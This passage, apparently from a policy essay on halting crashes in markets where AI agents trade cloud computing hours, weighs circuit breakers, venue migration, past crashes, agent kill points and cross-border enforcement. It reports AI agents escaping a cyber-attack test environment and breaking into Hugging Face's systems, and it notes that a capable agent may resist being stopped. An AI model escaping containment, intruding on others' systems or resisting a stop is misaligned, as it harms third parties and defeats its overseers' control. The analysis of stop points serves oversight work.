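The hardest problem for this view is a crash in which no agent breaks its owner's rules. Reid and colleagues warn that some failures arise from interactions between agents and are beyond any one organisation's controls. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) describes one mechanism, a supplier's model update, which can change the behaviour of every agent built on that model at once. Limits on each agent would not show the combined effect.

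In Wang and Saxena's simulation, each of 400 agents holds 300 shares worth $100 each. In a calm market, selling one agent's shares lowers the price by about 12 cents, so its owner would notice little effect and has little reason to sell slowly. Together the agents hold 120,000 shares. A program that sells that many over ten minutes lowers the price by 2.6%, but the market crashes when the agents sell them all within a few minutes.

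Opponents of halts can reply that a firm doesn't need to see other firms' agents, because it can see the price. The controls that prevented crashes in this simulation work this way. One freezes an agent's new orders for ten minutes after the price falls unusually fast, and another stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3%. Neither requires a shared authority or contact between firms.

Partial adoption could help too. With agents based on DeepSeek, the fake headline caused a crash in 92% of runs with 200 agents but only 2% of runs with 100. If half of the 200 agents had ignored the headline until another source confirmed it, most runs would probably have avoided a crash, although some of them might still have sold as the price fell.

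The reply depends on firms adopting these controls. None of the seven trading systems whose code Wang and Saxena inspected enforces a loss or position limit outside the model. They also cite a survey in which 72% of US banks had no kill switch for AI models or no procedure for reporting failures. If every firm froze its agents at the same price, the whole market would halt with no plan for reopening.

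The law could require each owner to set limits on its agents' trading without giving anyone the power to halt a market. A fine for trading without limits would be much easier to enforce than liability for a crash, because a court would only have to check whether the limits existed. Owners could choose different thresholds, so some agents would still be buying when others stopped.

### The four venues without a market-wide halt

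Suppose there is no common breaker, but some owners have told their agents not to act on a sudden price change until a second source confirms it. When the feed reports $0.20, those agents check recent trades, see prices near $2 and hold back. This works on all four venues, including the direct deals on D, because the rule belongs to the agent. The effect on smart-contract market C depends on how many owners have set such a rule. If C holds 10,000 hours and $20,000 as before, and the agents that hold back account for a matching share of the sales, the results are:

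| Share of selling agents that hold back | Hours sold to C | Lowest price on C |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,952 | $1.40 |
| Half | 976 | $1.66 |
| Three-quarters | 488 | $1.82 |

With three-quarters holding back, the price never reaches the $1.80 at which the other plans would halt trading. Owners could also prevent much of the harm to outsiders by forbidding their agents to sell hours that their own software is using.

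If nobody holds back, the low price still attracts buyers. Ignoring fees, a trader who knows that the feed is wrong can buy all 1,952 hours back from C for $3,267 and sell them for $3,904 once the price is $2 again. The purchase returns C's price to $2, so nobody has to organise a reopening. The trader's $637 profit comes from owners who let their agents sell too cheaply, which gives those owners a reason to set better limits. Meanwhile, the hospital can rent its computer at any time for less than usual.

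But this recovery depends on buyers who know that $2 is the right price. If most of the agents with money to spend rely on the same feed, or on a model that makes the same mistake, few will buy. The price could then stay low until people noticed the error, and by then lenders might have sold hours that borrowers had pledged as security.

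## Does halting some venues help if others stay open?

Almost every plan for halting trade in cloud-computer hours would let some trading continue. A public halt would stop 70% of trading, a joint agreement 90%, and smart-contract market C's own circuit breaker only 20%.

Supporters of a public authority or a joint agreement argue that halting only some venues can make a crash worse, because sellers move their orders to venues that are still open, which economists call migration. If migration is strong, a halt is safe only when nearly every venue takes part, and an emergency council that pauses one protocol may hurt everyone else in the market. If migration is limited, venues can halt on their own, and the case for a public authority or joint agreement is much weaker.

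### Theories of migration

After the 1987 crash, US officials mostly assumed that halting one market would send traders to others. In 1988 the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, a committee of senior regulators, called it vital to coordinate halts among all share-related markets, according to the Chicago Fed's *Circuit Breakers* (1998). The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy goes further, explaining the Brady report's reasoning as being that any attempt to halt one market will "inevitably" lead traders to move to another.

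The economist Charles Morris argued in *Coordinating circuit breakers in stock and futures markets* (1990) that trading halts on the NYSE and the Chicago futures market have to start at the same time. Traders can sell the same basket of shares in either market, as stocks or as futures. If only one market halts, people who still want to sell go to the other, which then needs more buyers than usual, and its price swings more. This reasoning assumes that sellers are in too much of a hurry to wait and that buyers don't follow them. Clapham, Gomber and Panz point out in *Coordination of Circuit Breakers?* that Morris reached his conclusion by argument, without a formal model or data.

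*Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) models a dominant market, where trading is easiest, and a smaller satellite market. As traders switch to the satellite market, its price swings grow, but it also becomes more liquid, meaning people can trade more there without moving the price. The dominant market becomes calmer and less liquid.

Clapham and colleagues cite this model for the claim that orders migrate when only the dominant market halts, but Subrahmanyam's circuit breaker halts both markets. The result therefore also complicates the case for market-wide halts, because it implies that traders may change venue even if every venue will halt. It also differs from Morris's argument about buyers, since the satellite market gains liquidity along with the extra orders.

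### Orders and depth in the four-venue example

The disagreement comes down to whether buyers move as readily as sellers. Depth is the quantity that a venue can absorb before its price moves by a given amount. Suppose the price falls in proportion to sell orders divided by depth, and that A and B, with 70% of both, halt. A share *m* of their sell orders moves to C and D, and so does a share *k* of their depth. Compared with the fall if nobody had halted, the fall on C and D is

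(0.3 + 0.7*m*) / (0.3 + 0.7*k*)

The halt makes the fall on C and D worse exactly when *m*, the share of orders that moves there, is greater than *k*, the share of depth that moves. If half the orders move but no depth does, the fall is 0.65/0.3, or 2.17 times its original size. If a quarter of the depth moves as well, it is 0.65/0.475, or 1.37 times its original size. If half the depth moves but only a quarter of the orders, the fall shrinks to 0.73 times its original size.

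In the example, the price was falling from $2 to $1.40. If A and B halt at $1.80 and no depth moves, the price on the open venues falls another 87 cents instead of 40, to 93 cents. If a quarter of the depth moves, it falls another 55 cents, to $1.25.

Adding more venues to a halt can make things worse for those left out. The table assumes that half of the halted orders move:

| Who halts | Share of trade halted | Fall on open venues if no depth moves | Fall if a quarter of the depth moves |
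|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 1.33 times | 1.14 times |
| A and B | 70% | 2.17 times | 1.37 times |
| A, B and C | 90% | 5.5 times | 1.69 times |

The last row probably overstates the danger, because each agent on D has to find its own buyer and many would not find one. But it shows a weakness in an agreement that covers 90% of the market. Its members would be safe during the halt, while the few traders outside it would take a much larger shock.

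Sellers can lose less in total even when prices fall further on the open venues, because fewer of them sell at the low price. With *m* at 0.5 and *k* at 0.25, sellers trade 65% of the original quantity at a discount 1.37 times as large, so their combined loss is 0.89 times what it would have been without the halt. With *k* at zero, it is 1.41 times the loss without the halt. These figures assume that sellers who wait can later sell at the recovered price.

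All these figures are illustrative, and the values of *m* and *k* are guesses. The formula assumes that orders and depth are spread across the venues in the same proportions, that a low price attracts no new buyers, and that every extra order does equal damage. On C, each extra hour lowers the price by less than the one before, so the same orders would take C's price to about $1.08 instead of 93 cents. But if traders on C and D withdraw their own offers when A and B close, *k* is negative and the formula is too optimistic.

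### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

In the Flash Crash, critics blamed one partial halt for worsening the fall, while another came just before the recovery.

NYSE switched a stock from automatic trading to slower, manual trading when its price reached a "liquidity replenishment point". According to SEC (2010), more stocks reached these points between 2:00 and 2:30 p.m., shortly before the worst of the crash. Other exchanges kept trading the same stocks automatically. Some exchanges also declared "self-help", which allowed them to ignore the prices of an exchange that seemed to be malfunctioning, in this case NYSE Arca.

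Mary Schapiro, then SEC chair, said "disparate trading rules and conventions across the exchanges" had made the disruption worse, Euromoney's *FX comment* reports. The following month the SEC approved halts that stop trading in a stock on every exchange at once, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). But the final SEC and CFTC report covers NYSE's slow trading and the self-help declarations under "additional factors", separately from its account of the main selling.

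Much of that selling was in the E-mini, an S&P 500 future traded at CME. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., investors who were reducing their holdings sold a net 80,000 contracts, while those increasing theirs bought about 50,000. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at CME paused E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, prices stabilised, according to the regulators' report quoted in Drum (2010). The E-mini started to recover, followed by SPY, a fund tracking the S&P 500 that had kept trading during the pause.

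The fund manager whose large order had added to the selling kept selling until 2:51, while prices were rising, so the price turned at the pause, before the selling program finished. CME Group (2010) says the pause let traders enter new orders and led to the rally. CME has an interest in that conclusion, but an independent committee advising the regulators also thought the pause had worked well. The committee warned that a five-second pause might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

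Even so, buyers might have returned at those prices without the pause. The pause also did little for individual stocks. FOW reports that a second collapse in liquidity began at about 2:45, and some shares traded for a penny.

The two interventions probably had different effects because traders could easily get around only one of them. When a stock slowed on NYSE, sellers could send their orders to a rival exchange with fewer buyers. Nobody could sell an E-mini anywhere else, and five seconds was hardly long enough for most people to find a substitute. Halting the venue where the selling starts may therefore help even if related markets stay open.

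### The sterling crash of 7 October 2016

Currencies have no home exchange, and most trading happens directly between banks and other dealers or on competing electronic platforms. Just after midnight in London on 7 October 2016, the pound fell almost 9% against the dollar in less than a minute. CME paused trading in sterling futures during the fall, but trading in the currency itself, called spot trading, continued.

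BIS's *The sterling 'flash event' of 7 October 2016* (2017) reconstructs the crash second by second:

| Time | Sterling futures at CME | Spot price of a pound on the Reuters platform |
|---|---|---|
| 00:07:03 to 00:07:11 | Open | Falls from $1.2600 to $1.2494 in heavy but orderly selling |
| 00:07:15 | A 10-second pause begins | $1.24, and the gap between buying and selling prices widens sharply |
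| 00:07:29 | Price hits its lower limit for the day, so nobody can trade below it | Still falling |
| 00:07:34 | At the limit | $1.20, with no buy orders left on several platforms |
| 00:07:41 | At the limit | $1.1491, the lowest price on the platform |
| 00:09:29 | A two-minute halt begins | Moving within a wide range |
| 00:11:29 | Reopens with a lower limit | Still unsettled |

By about 00:20 the pound had settled 2.2% below its starting price. More than four-fifths of the fall to the lowest price came after the first pause began. This is consistent with the case for coordinated halts, but BIS could not separate the effect of the pause from that of the steep fall just before it. Sterling trading is thin at that hour, and less experienced staff were on duty. Dealers also had to sell pounds to hedge option contracts as the price fell.

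BIS did identify a way the futures pause could have spread the damage. Some dealers relied on data from CME and Reuters, and they withdrew when trading stopped on CME and buy orders ran out on Reuters. Bank Underground's *The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode* (2018) similarly suggests that some dealers use futures to guide the prices they offer, but says it is hard to know how much weight to give this explanation. In the formula, the pause would have made *k* negative. The spot market could suffer even if no sellers moved there, because it lost buyers.

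CME normally handled only 5% to 10% of sterling trading, so a venue's influence on prices may be much greater than its size suggests. C has 20% of the trade in cloud-computer hours, but any agent can read its prices. If agents elsewhere use those prices as a guide, pausing C could disturb A more than C's share suggests.

Afterward, some dealers cancelled or repriced their trades by private agreement. But market participants told BIS they did not feel able to agree on the day's lowest price, which some contracts depended on, because they feared breaking competition or conduct rules. Owners of A and B might hesitate to agree on a reopening price for the same reason.

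US share markets had a milder version of this problem in March 2020, when S&P 500 futures repeatedly hit their overnight limit while SPY continued to trade. Optiver's *Market-wide circuit breakers* reports that the index values implied by the two were at times more than 2% apart, and that total volume fell by nearly 90%. Optiver is a trading firm that favors keeping futures open, so it has a stake in this account. Its figures suggest that most traders stopped trading instead of moving to the market that was still open.

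### What happened when European exchanges stopped

Europe has far more cases. Clapham and colleagues studied 2,337 trading interruptions in Germany's 30 leading shares between January 2011 and September 2015. During that period, Xetra, the main trading system for German shares, interrupted trading in a stock when its price moved too far. Three rival venues, Chi-X, Turquoise and Bats, had no such mechanism and stayed open.

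If migration were strong, trade on the three rivals should have risen during these interruptions. It nearly stopped:

| Measure | 15 minutes before | During the interruption |
|---|---|---|
| Trade per minute on the three open venues | €320,000 | €40,000 |
| Depth close to the current price on those venues | €290,000 | €50,000 |
| Gap between the best buying and selling prices there | 0.10% | 0.41% |
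| Xetra's share of all trade | 66% | 79% |

Price swings on the open venues also fell by 36%. If the change in trade is used as a rough stand-in for the change in orders, the formula gives an *m* of about −0.44 and a *k* of about −0.42. Orders and depth fell by almost the same amount, so there was no reason for the price to fall faster. The stand-in is imperfect because some people who wanted to sell probably gave up when they saw the cost.

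Clapham and colleagues attribute much of this to high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell in fractions of a second on several venues at once. When Xetra stops, these firms lose their best guide to the price and the easiest place to sell what they have just bought. Trade concentrated on Xetra more strongly when these firms were more active, as estimated from the number of orders per trade, and also in stocks whose trade was normally more spread out.

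Clapham and colleagues conclude that exchanges don't need to coordinate their halts as long as traders agree on one dominant venue. They add that coordination might become necessary if trading became so scattered that no venue dominated.

*Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020) found a similar pattern across 20 European venues between April and December 2016. When a stock's main market halted, traders on smaller venues cancelled more than twice as many orders as they entered. The gap between buying and selling prices there grew from 0.4% to 1.1%, and price swings fell by 70%. Guillaumie and colleagues call this a "hidden" circuit breaker.

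When a smaller venue halted, orders moved to the main market, where new orders rose by 28%, then dropped by half once the smaller venue reopened. The gap between buying and selling prices on the main market didn't change, and its price swings grew only slightly during the halt. A small venue can apparently halt alone without hurting the main one, which supports giving C its own circuit breaker if A is the main market.

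These studies provide only limited evidence about a crash. An interruption on Xetra lasts only about two minutes and takes the form of an auction, so traders can leave their orders at the main market and wait. Xetra also keeps its thresholds secret, which makes it harder for traders to act before an interruption. Both studies left out cases where trading in the same stock stopped repeatedly in quick succession, although Guillaumie and colleagues consider these the clearest cases of market stress.

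Guillaumie and colleagues partly fill this gap by studying 24 June 2016, the day after the UK voted to leave the European Union. They counted 1,250 stock halts that day, 658 of them within ten minutes of another halt in the same stock. After a run of halts, price swings were smaller than before it began, both on the venue that had halted and on others trading the same stock. Europe's exchanges handled the shock without a common halt. However, the study compares the minutes before and after, so it can't rule out that the market would have calmed down anyway. Clapham and colleagues also found that trade concentrated less on Xetra on days when many stocks halted. The hidden halt may therefore be weaker in a market-wide crash, when people would most want it.

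Older US studies give the migration theory more support. Clapham and colleagues summarise research by Chakrabarty and others on mornings when NYSE opened a stock late while other venues already traded it. Trading on the other venues rose and helped establish the right price, but it cost far more and prices swung much more. A 1988 study by Fabozzi and Ma found that off-exchange prices became more volatile during NYSE halts, although trading declined. One likely reason the late-opening results differ from Germany's is that a late opening gives traders no auction with a fixed end to wait for.

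### Trade in close substitutes

Trading can also move between different goods. According to the UK Government's *Stock market circuit breakers*, if a breaker responds to only one market, investors will move to substitutes and take the volatility with them. *Intraday Rallies and Crashes* examines this for US stocks that halted individually. When one company's stock halts, traders who bet on the relationship between its price and another company's can carry the disturbance to the stock that is still open. Similarly, if a marketplace halted trade in computing hours on one type of chip, agents might sell hours on another.

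Not all the evidence points this way. Brugler, Linton and colleagues, in *The cross-sectional spillovers of single stock circuit breakers*, compared halts in London with price moves that almost triggered one. This is a better test than comparing the minutes before and after a halt, because the near misses show what a similar shock does when trading continues. According to Guillaumie and colleagues, an earlier paper by Brugler and Linton found that halts helped stop poor trading conditions from spreading to other stocks. Restrictions short of a halt may help too. *Circuit Breakers, Trading Collars, and Volatility Transmission Across Markets* found that a former NYSE rule restricting trades that exploited gaps between share and futures prices reduced the spread of volatility between the two markets to a limited extent.

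### The crypto crash of 10–11 October 2025

Cryptocurrency markets are closer to the four-venue example than stock markets are. Crypto markets never close, many exchanges in different countries trade the same coins, and no one can halt them all. On 10 October 2025 President Trump threatened new 100% tariffs on Chinese goods, and prices collapsed that evening. Exchanges force-closed about $19 billion of bets made with borrowed money within a day, according to the data company CoinGlass. Some markets paused, including the one on Liqwid, but there was no common halt.

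Prices on different venues diverged. USDe, a token meant to be worth a dollar, fell to about 65 cents on the exchange Binance while trading close to a dollar elsewhere. Normally traders would buy USDe on Binance and sell it elsewhere until the gap closed, but that requires moving money between venues quickly, which is difficult when every exchange is overloaded.

This crash is weak evidence about partial halts because there is no similar crash with a common halt to compare it with. It does show that some selling can't move to other venues. When a borrower's bet goes wrong, the exchange that lent the money sells the collateral itself, usually on its own market, so a halt there would delay the sale. In the cloud-computer example, hours pledged to a lender on A would stay on A. A halt would therefore do more good where much of the selling is forced, provided it gives borrowers time to add money.

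### How far these findings apply to agents

High-frequency traders can switch venues in a fraction of a second, but when Xetra stopped, they mostly left the market, so speed alone doesn't cause migration. These firms profit from the gap between buying and selling prices and can wait if trading becomes too risky. An agent instructed to sell may have no reason to wait, so it may look for another buyer. If selling agents migrate while the agents that normally buy withdraw, *m* is high and *k* is low or negative, the worst combination in the formula.

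European traders also had a dominant venue to wait for. Xetra had 66% of German share trade before an interruption, while A has 40% of the trade in cloud-computer hours. Nobody has designated A as the source of the official price, and agents may not treat it as one. The "hidden halt" is therefore the European finding least likely to apply to agent marketplaces, at least until one becomes the recognised leader.

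The effect of a halt also depends on why traders are selling. German traders pulled back partly because Xetra's interruption removed the price they relied on. In the example, the agents rely on a faulty feed outside all four venues. When A halts, the feed still reports $0.20, so the agents still have the same reason to sell. Correcting the feed during the halt would reduce *m*, but only for agents that check it again before moving.

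Agents built on the same model might all choose the same alternative, like the shopping agents in Reid and colleagues' energy example. If C received half of the orders halted on A and B, and D received none, C would have 2.75 times its normal orders. Without extra depth, its price would fall 2.75 times as far. Owners could make this less likely by giving agents different fallback instructions.

Other features of agent trade could make migration slower than among professional traders. An agent can't move to C if its owner has approved only A, or if C accepts only stablecoins and the agent can pay only by card. Most agents that shop for consumers today probably face such limits. Migration would therefore become a greater risk as open protocols spread and owners allow their agents to deal with more strangers.

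Depth also works differently in a smart-contract market than on an exchange. On Chi-X, traders could cancel their orders as soon as Xetra stopped. On C, the depth comes from a pool of deposits, which stay there until each depositor withdraws. Trading on C would probably continue through a halt elsewhere, at the depositors' expense. But some depositors may use agents to withdraw automatically, in which case C's depth could vanish as quickly as it did on Chi-X.

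The finding about auctions should carry over best, because it doesn't depend on how fast or clever the traders are. If A refuses all orders for 15 minutes, an agent that needs to sell has to look elsewhere. If A instead starts an auction immediately, with a known end time, the agent can place its order and wait, as traders on Xetra do. A and B could offer this even if C and D stayed open. An owner could also instruct the agent to choose the auction whenever the price on an open venue is far below the last price on A.

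## Can a halt be enforced on agents and venues beyond one authority's reach?

Only agents whose owners are willing to wait will stay for an auction on platform A. The others will look for buyers on smart-contract market C or through direct deals, where a halt can stop them only if someone has power over the market, the agent or its owner.

The plans differ in how they would make agents and venues comply. A public authority relies on companies' fear of punishment, and gatekeepers rely on agents' need for their services. A protocol relies on its own code, and an agreement relies on the deposits its members have paid. Opponents of a market-wide halt would let each agent's owner decide whether to stop it.

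### Six places to stop an agent

An AI agent consists mainly of a model that decides what to do and an ordinary program that carries it out. When the model outputs "sell 100 hours at $1.50", nothing happens until the program, which holds the owner's login for platform A, sends the order. The model and the program usually run on different companies' servers.

In *The Law of Stop*, Perez identifies six places where someone could interrupt such a system. For an agent that sells cloud-computer hours, they work like this:

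| Place | Who usually controls it | What stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Its developer | New decisions | Offers the agent has already posted |
| The program's connections to venues and tools | The agent's owner | Trade through that connection | Trade through another connection |
| The program's server | The owner or a cloud host | The program | A copy that someone starts on another server |
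| The model's servers | The developer | Replies to the program | The program, and orders it has already sent |
| The chips | The chip maker or a regulator | The model, if the chips have such a control | Chips already sold, because export controls cover their purchase and not their use |
| The power supply | A utility or data centre | Everything that runs on that supply | Offers and payments recorded elsewhere |

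Suppose an agent has 100 hours to sell. At 3:00 it offers them on A and, by message, to a possible buyer on D, planning to withdraw one offer if the other is accepted. At 3:01 the developer cuts off the model, but both offers still stand. If buyers accept both at 3:02 and the program completes sales automatically, the owner has sold the same hours twice.

When the model was cut off, the agent therefore lost its judgment before it stopped trading. A clean halt would require the owner, developer and hosts to act together in a sensible order. Perez found no law that provides for a stop at several places at once, and none that covers the servers, chips or power supply. Engineers have proposed chips that stop working unless someone periodically renews their permission, but no law requires them.

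The agent's owner controls its connections, but the company that runs platform A controls the other end of any connection to A. If A rejects every order, the halt works regardless of which model produced the orders, where the program runs or whether the agent cooperates. That last condition is important because a capable agent may resist an attempt to stop it. Refusing trades at the venue is therefore the most dependable kind of halt, but each refusal covers only one venue.

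### Who has stopped harmful AI systems

Perez also studied how often anyone stops an AI system while it is doing harm. He used a copy of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, taken in May, which listed 1,480 incidents from 2003 to 2026. He set aside 80 to develop his classification rules, then had Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex separately classify the other 1,400. He excluded 187 of those because the AI was only incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

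In 972 of these incidents, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. A company that withdrew its product after the harm was complete did not count as stopping it. The other 241 stops came from several sources:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| The company's own decision | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
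| An automatic cut-off inside the system | 32 |

Companies most often stopped their own systems, as Microsoft did in 2016 when it took its chatbot Tay offline within a day. This gives some support to leaving it to owners to halt their agents. But in 340 of the incidents without a stop, someone had the means to stop the system and didn't use them. Automatic cut-offs, the closest equivalent to a circuit breaker, were the rarest kind of stop. They may be more useful than the count suggests, because a cut-off that prevents harm often leaves no incident to report.

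In the remaining 632 incidents a stop was possible, but Perez found that legal authority was missing in 506 of them and technology in 126. One of the 506 incidents involved COMPAS, software that US courts used for years to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Critics documented its errors and racial skew, but nobody had set up a body to review, suspend or withdraw it.

The balance depends heavily on the kind of harm and the kind of system:

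| Incidents where a stop was possible but absent | Legal authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 |
| Systems that don't act on their own | 467 | 71 |
| Agentic systems | 5 | 30 |

A crash among trading agents would be an economic harm caused by agentic systems, so it belongs to two groups of cases that suggest opposite answers about whether authority or technology is missing. Of the 30 agentic cases that lacked technology, 23 involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents. A machine has to detect danger in time to stop a car before it hits someone, but the company's computers only have to reject an order to stop a sale on A. For A and B, the economic cases are probably the better guide, and the main thing missing is authority. On D, and on C if its program has no pause function, the technology is missing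 too.

The catalogue is also limited to incidents that someone reported publicly. The two models agreed in about 80% of cases on what had stopped a system, but in only about 60% on whether a stop had been feasible. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, those results score 0.46 and 0.32. The scores are low partly because most incidents fall into one category, which makes chance agreement high.

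Perez resolved the disagreements under rules he had set in advance. He also rechecked 24 of the harder cases where the models had agreed, and changed five. Two models from different companies can evidently make the same mistake, which is also a concern with agents in a market.

The split between legal and technical gaps is the least certain result, because Perez has no measure of how well the models agreed on it. It also depends on his decision to count deepfakes and other AI-generated content spread through platforms as legal gaps. The finding that most harmful systems keep running is firmer, since resolving the disputed cases the other way would raise the figure from 80% to about 86%.

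### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped an environment for testing their ability to attack computer systems. About 700 of them broke into systems at Hugging Face, which detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing its source. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, as *The Law of Stop* recounts.

Hugging Face could act first because it was defending its own systems and didn't need to know who owned the agents. OpenAI could have stopped them at the source, but for days it didn't know they were responsible. If halting a market depended on finding the owner of every selling agent, most of the selling would be over before anyone contacted the owners.

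OpenAI's first account described one system that had strayed, but later investigations found hundreds of agents. An order to stop "the agent" responsible would have left most of them running. Requiring a venue to refuse all trading orders avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on counting the agents first.

The comparison with a market is limited because an intruder has no right to be in someone else's systems, while an agent that sells on A is usually a customer. The law on shutting out particular software is also unsettled. Perez describes how LinkedIn blocked hiQ, a company that was collecting data from its site. Courts first ordered LinkedIn to let hiQ back in, and LinkedIn took more than five years to win on the basis of its user agreement. A venue would be legally safer if its terms of service let it briefly refuse everyone's orders than if it tried to block only the agents causing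 trouble.

### Tornado Cash and contracts that nobody controls

Neither A's terms of service nor a regulator's order can do much to stop a smart contract that nobody can change. The US Treasury ran into this problem when it sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022. The sanctions barred US persons from any dealings with Tornado Cash. They also covered its website address and associated cryptocurrency addresses, according to Morgan Lewis' *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC's Tornado Cash Sanctions* (2024).

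Six Tornado Cash users sued the Treasury over its sanctions on the service. They lost in the first court but won on appeal in November 2024. Greenberg Traurig's *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Sanction of Tornado Cash Crypto Code* (2024) explains that the Treasury had relied on a law that lets it block foreign "property". The appeals judges held that the unchangeable contracts were not property, because nobody can own them or exclude others from using them.

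The contracts kept running while the sanctions were in force. *Ooki DAO Default Judgment*, written by the law firm Kramer Levin before the appeal ruling, noted that Tornado Cash was still operating. The government's order could restrain only people and companies that feared US law. If C's program can't be changed, a halt order addressed to C would have the same weakness.

The Fifth Circuit's Tornado Cash ruling is narrow because it interprets one law about property. Congress could pass another that forbids people to trade through a smart contract during a halt, whether or not anyone owns the contract. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* notes that many blockchain organisations keep some control over their networks, and that the court's reasoning would probably not protect them.

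That distinction could discourage developers who want to keep regulators out from including a pause function, because a court can order whoever controls one to use it but has nobody to order in a market without one. Leaving it out would give users no protection against theft or a faulty price feed, as Balancer's users found when their pools' pause windows had expired.

### Ooki DAO and contracts that a group controls

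The Ooki DAO case shows how a court deals with a market that can be paused. Ooki DAO was a decentralised autonomous organisation whose smart contracts let people bet on cryptocurrency prices with borrowed money. The company bZeroX ran the contracts until August 2021 and held keys that could pause trading. It then handed control to the holders of a governance token, who could pause trading by voting.

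The CFTC, the US futures regulator, sued the organisation in September 2022, alleging that the founders had made the transfer to escape regulation. It couldn't find anyone to accept the complaint, so it posted it in the website's help chat and in an online forum, and Judge William Orrick accepted this as proper notice. The organisation blocked US visitors from its website the next month, according to Fortune's *The obscure DAO at the center of a case* (2022), but nobody came to court to defend it.

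In June 2023 Orrick ruled for the CFTC by default, which meant that he took its factual claims as true. He held that the token holders formed an association, which the law treats as a "person" that can break it. CFTC (2023) called this part of the decision precedent-setting. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Judgment* (2023) contains four main orders:

- Ooki DAO must pay a penalty of $643,542.
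- It must permanently stop offering or carrying out the unlawful trades.
- It must take down the web pages that offer them.
- Any company in the United States that provides web hosting or domain names for those pages, and has notice of the order, must remove the pages it controls.

None of these orders names a token holder or tells anyone to use the pause function. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023), Orrick explained the focus on the website, writing that removing it "may be the only way" to give the injunction any effect. He also accepted the CFTC's allegation that the trading platform was still operating almost nine months after the suit began.

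Taking down a website leaves the smart contracts on the blockchain. Kramer Levin explains that people with technical skill can still reach them through other software, and that blocking access on the blockchain itself would probably take a coordinated international effort. The remedy the court relied on would have the least effect on agents, because a person who can't find the website may give up, but an agent that deals with smart contracts directly doesn't need it.

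The penalty was also hard to collect. Kramer Levin notes that tokens are difficult to connect with real people, that whoever holds the keys to the organisation's treasury is probably outside the US, and that the founders had already settled with the CFTC. The firm doubts Orrick's view that staying away from court was a strategy. Anyone who appeared would have paid for the defence and identified themselves as someone to collect from, so each token holder had a reason to leave the defence to others.

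Because nobody contested the facts, the case is better evidence of how far a court will go than of how such a market would defend itself. It also suggests that if lawmakers want to be able to reach an emergency council, its members should be named and enough of them should be in countries that recognise the halt. If C's rules named five members, with at least three in such countries, a court could order those three to pause the market, and they would have enough signatures to do it.

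### Orders across borders

Judge Orrick had authority over Ooki DAO because it offered trades to people in the United States, its token holders had voted there, and its founders had promoted it there. His order to web hosts applied only within the United States.

Courts disagree about how much further such orders can go. *The Law of Stop* contrasts two cases about Google's search results. In 2017 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order to remove certain results worldwide. In 2019 the European Union's highest court declined to require worldwide removal under EU privacy law. Courts could also disagree about the reach of a halt order to a payment network or model developer.

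Some orders have unplanned worldwide effects. When Anthropic withdrew two models to comply with the US directive of June 2026, European and Asian customers lost access without any decision by their own governments. A government can therefore affect much foreign trade through a company on its own territory, but it lacks similar power over a company elsewhere.

Suppose that a crash in cloud-computer hours begins on A in the US and spreads to B in Europe. Many of the sellers use a Chinese developer's model, and their programs run on a British cloud host. US officials can order A to stop if Congress has given them the power, but for the other three companies they have to ask someone else. The AI laws those officials could use are a poor fit:

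| Whom to ask | What they could do under AI law | Why it might not help |
|---|---|---|
| EU officials | Restrict or withdraw an AI model or system from the EU market | The measures act on AI products, so B could stay open to other agents |
| UK officials | Nothing specific, since the UK had no binding AI statute in July 2026 | They would need another law or the host's cooperation |
| Chinese regulators | Order an AI service to suspend if its provider refuses to correct a breach, or in serious cases | The rule concerns mainly illegal content, and selling hours isn't illegal |

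The EU has the strongest rule for extending a halt from one country to others. If the authorities find that a member state was justified in acting against an AI system that breaks the rules, every member state must restrict that system. But the first country can give the company up to 15 working days to fix or withdraw it. If the system complies with the rules but is still dangerous, the Commission only decides whether the national measure was justified, and may propose other measures. Agents that all work as intended would more likely fall under this weaker procedure.

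Requests without legal force sometimes work. In June 2026 OpenAI delayed the release of its GPT-5.6 model, under protest, because the US government asked it to. Perez attributes the government's leverage to voluntary agreements with AI companies. A US request would carry less weight with a developer in China, which has more to fear from the Chinese government.

A contract like the one banks signed to honour each other's stays on derivatives could extend the halt across these borders, but it would bind the Chinese developer only if the developer chose to sign.

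On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the US announced a channel with China for communicating about AI incidents. The channel gives each government someone to contact, which the operators in the cloud-computer example lack, but it does not by itself oblige either side to halt anything. For the channel to help, the two governments would also have to treat a fall in the price of computing time as an AI incident. If no agent malfunctions or breaks into anything, a crash might look to them like an ordinary market decline.

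### How much of the market each plan can bind

A new venue in a country without a halt law would weaken most of the plans. If venue E opened there, refused to halt and took a fifth of the trade of each of the other four venues, it would have 20% of all trade, and A's share would fall from 40% to 32%.

| Plan | Who has to obey | Four venues | With venue E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A US law alone | A | 40% | 32% |
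| Matching US and EU laws | A and B | 70% | 56% |
| Gatekeepers | Users of the main card network and C's stablecoin | Up to 90% | Up to 72%, or 92% if E accepts the same payments |
| Agreement among marketplaces | A, B and C | 90% | 72% |
| C's own circuit breaker | Everyone who trades on C | 20% | 16% |
| No market-wide halt | Each owner's agents | None | None |

The percentages measure how much trade each plan covers, but some plans can enforce a halt more reliably than others. C's breaker covers the least, but within C it works without anyone's compliance. The agreement covers 90% only while its members choose to stay. The gatekeepers' figure assumes that they recognise every agent, which card networks can't yet do.

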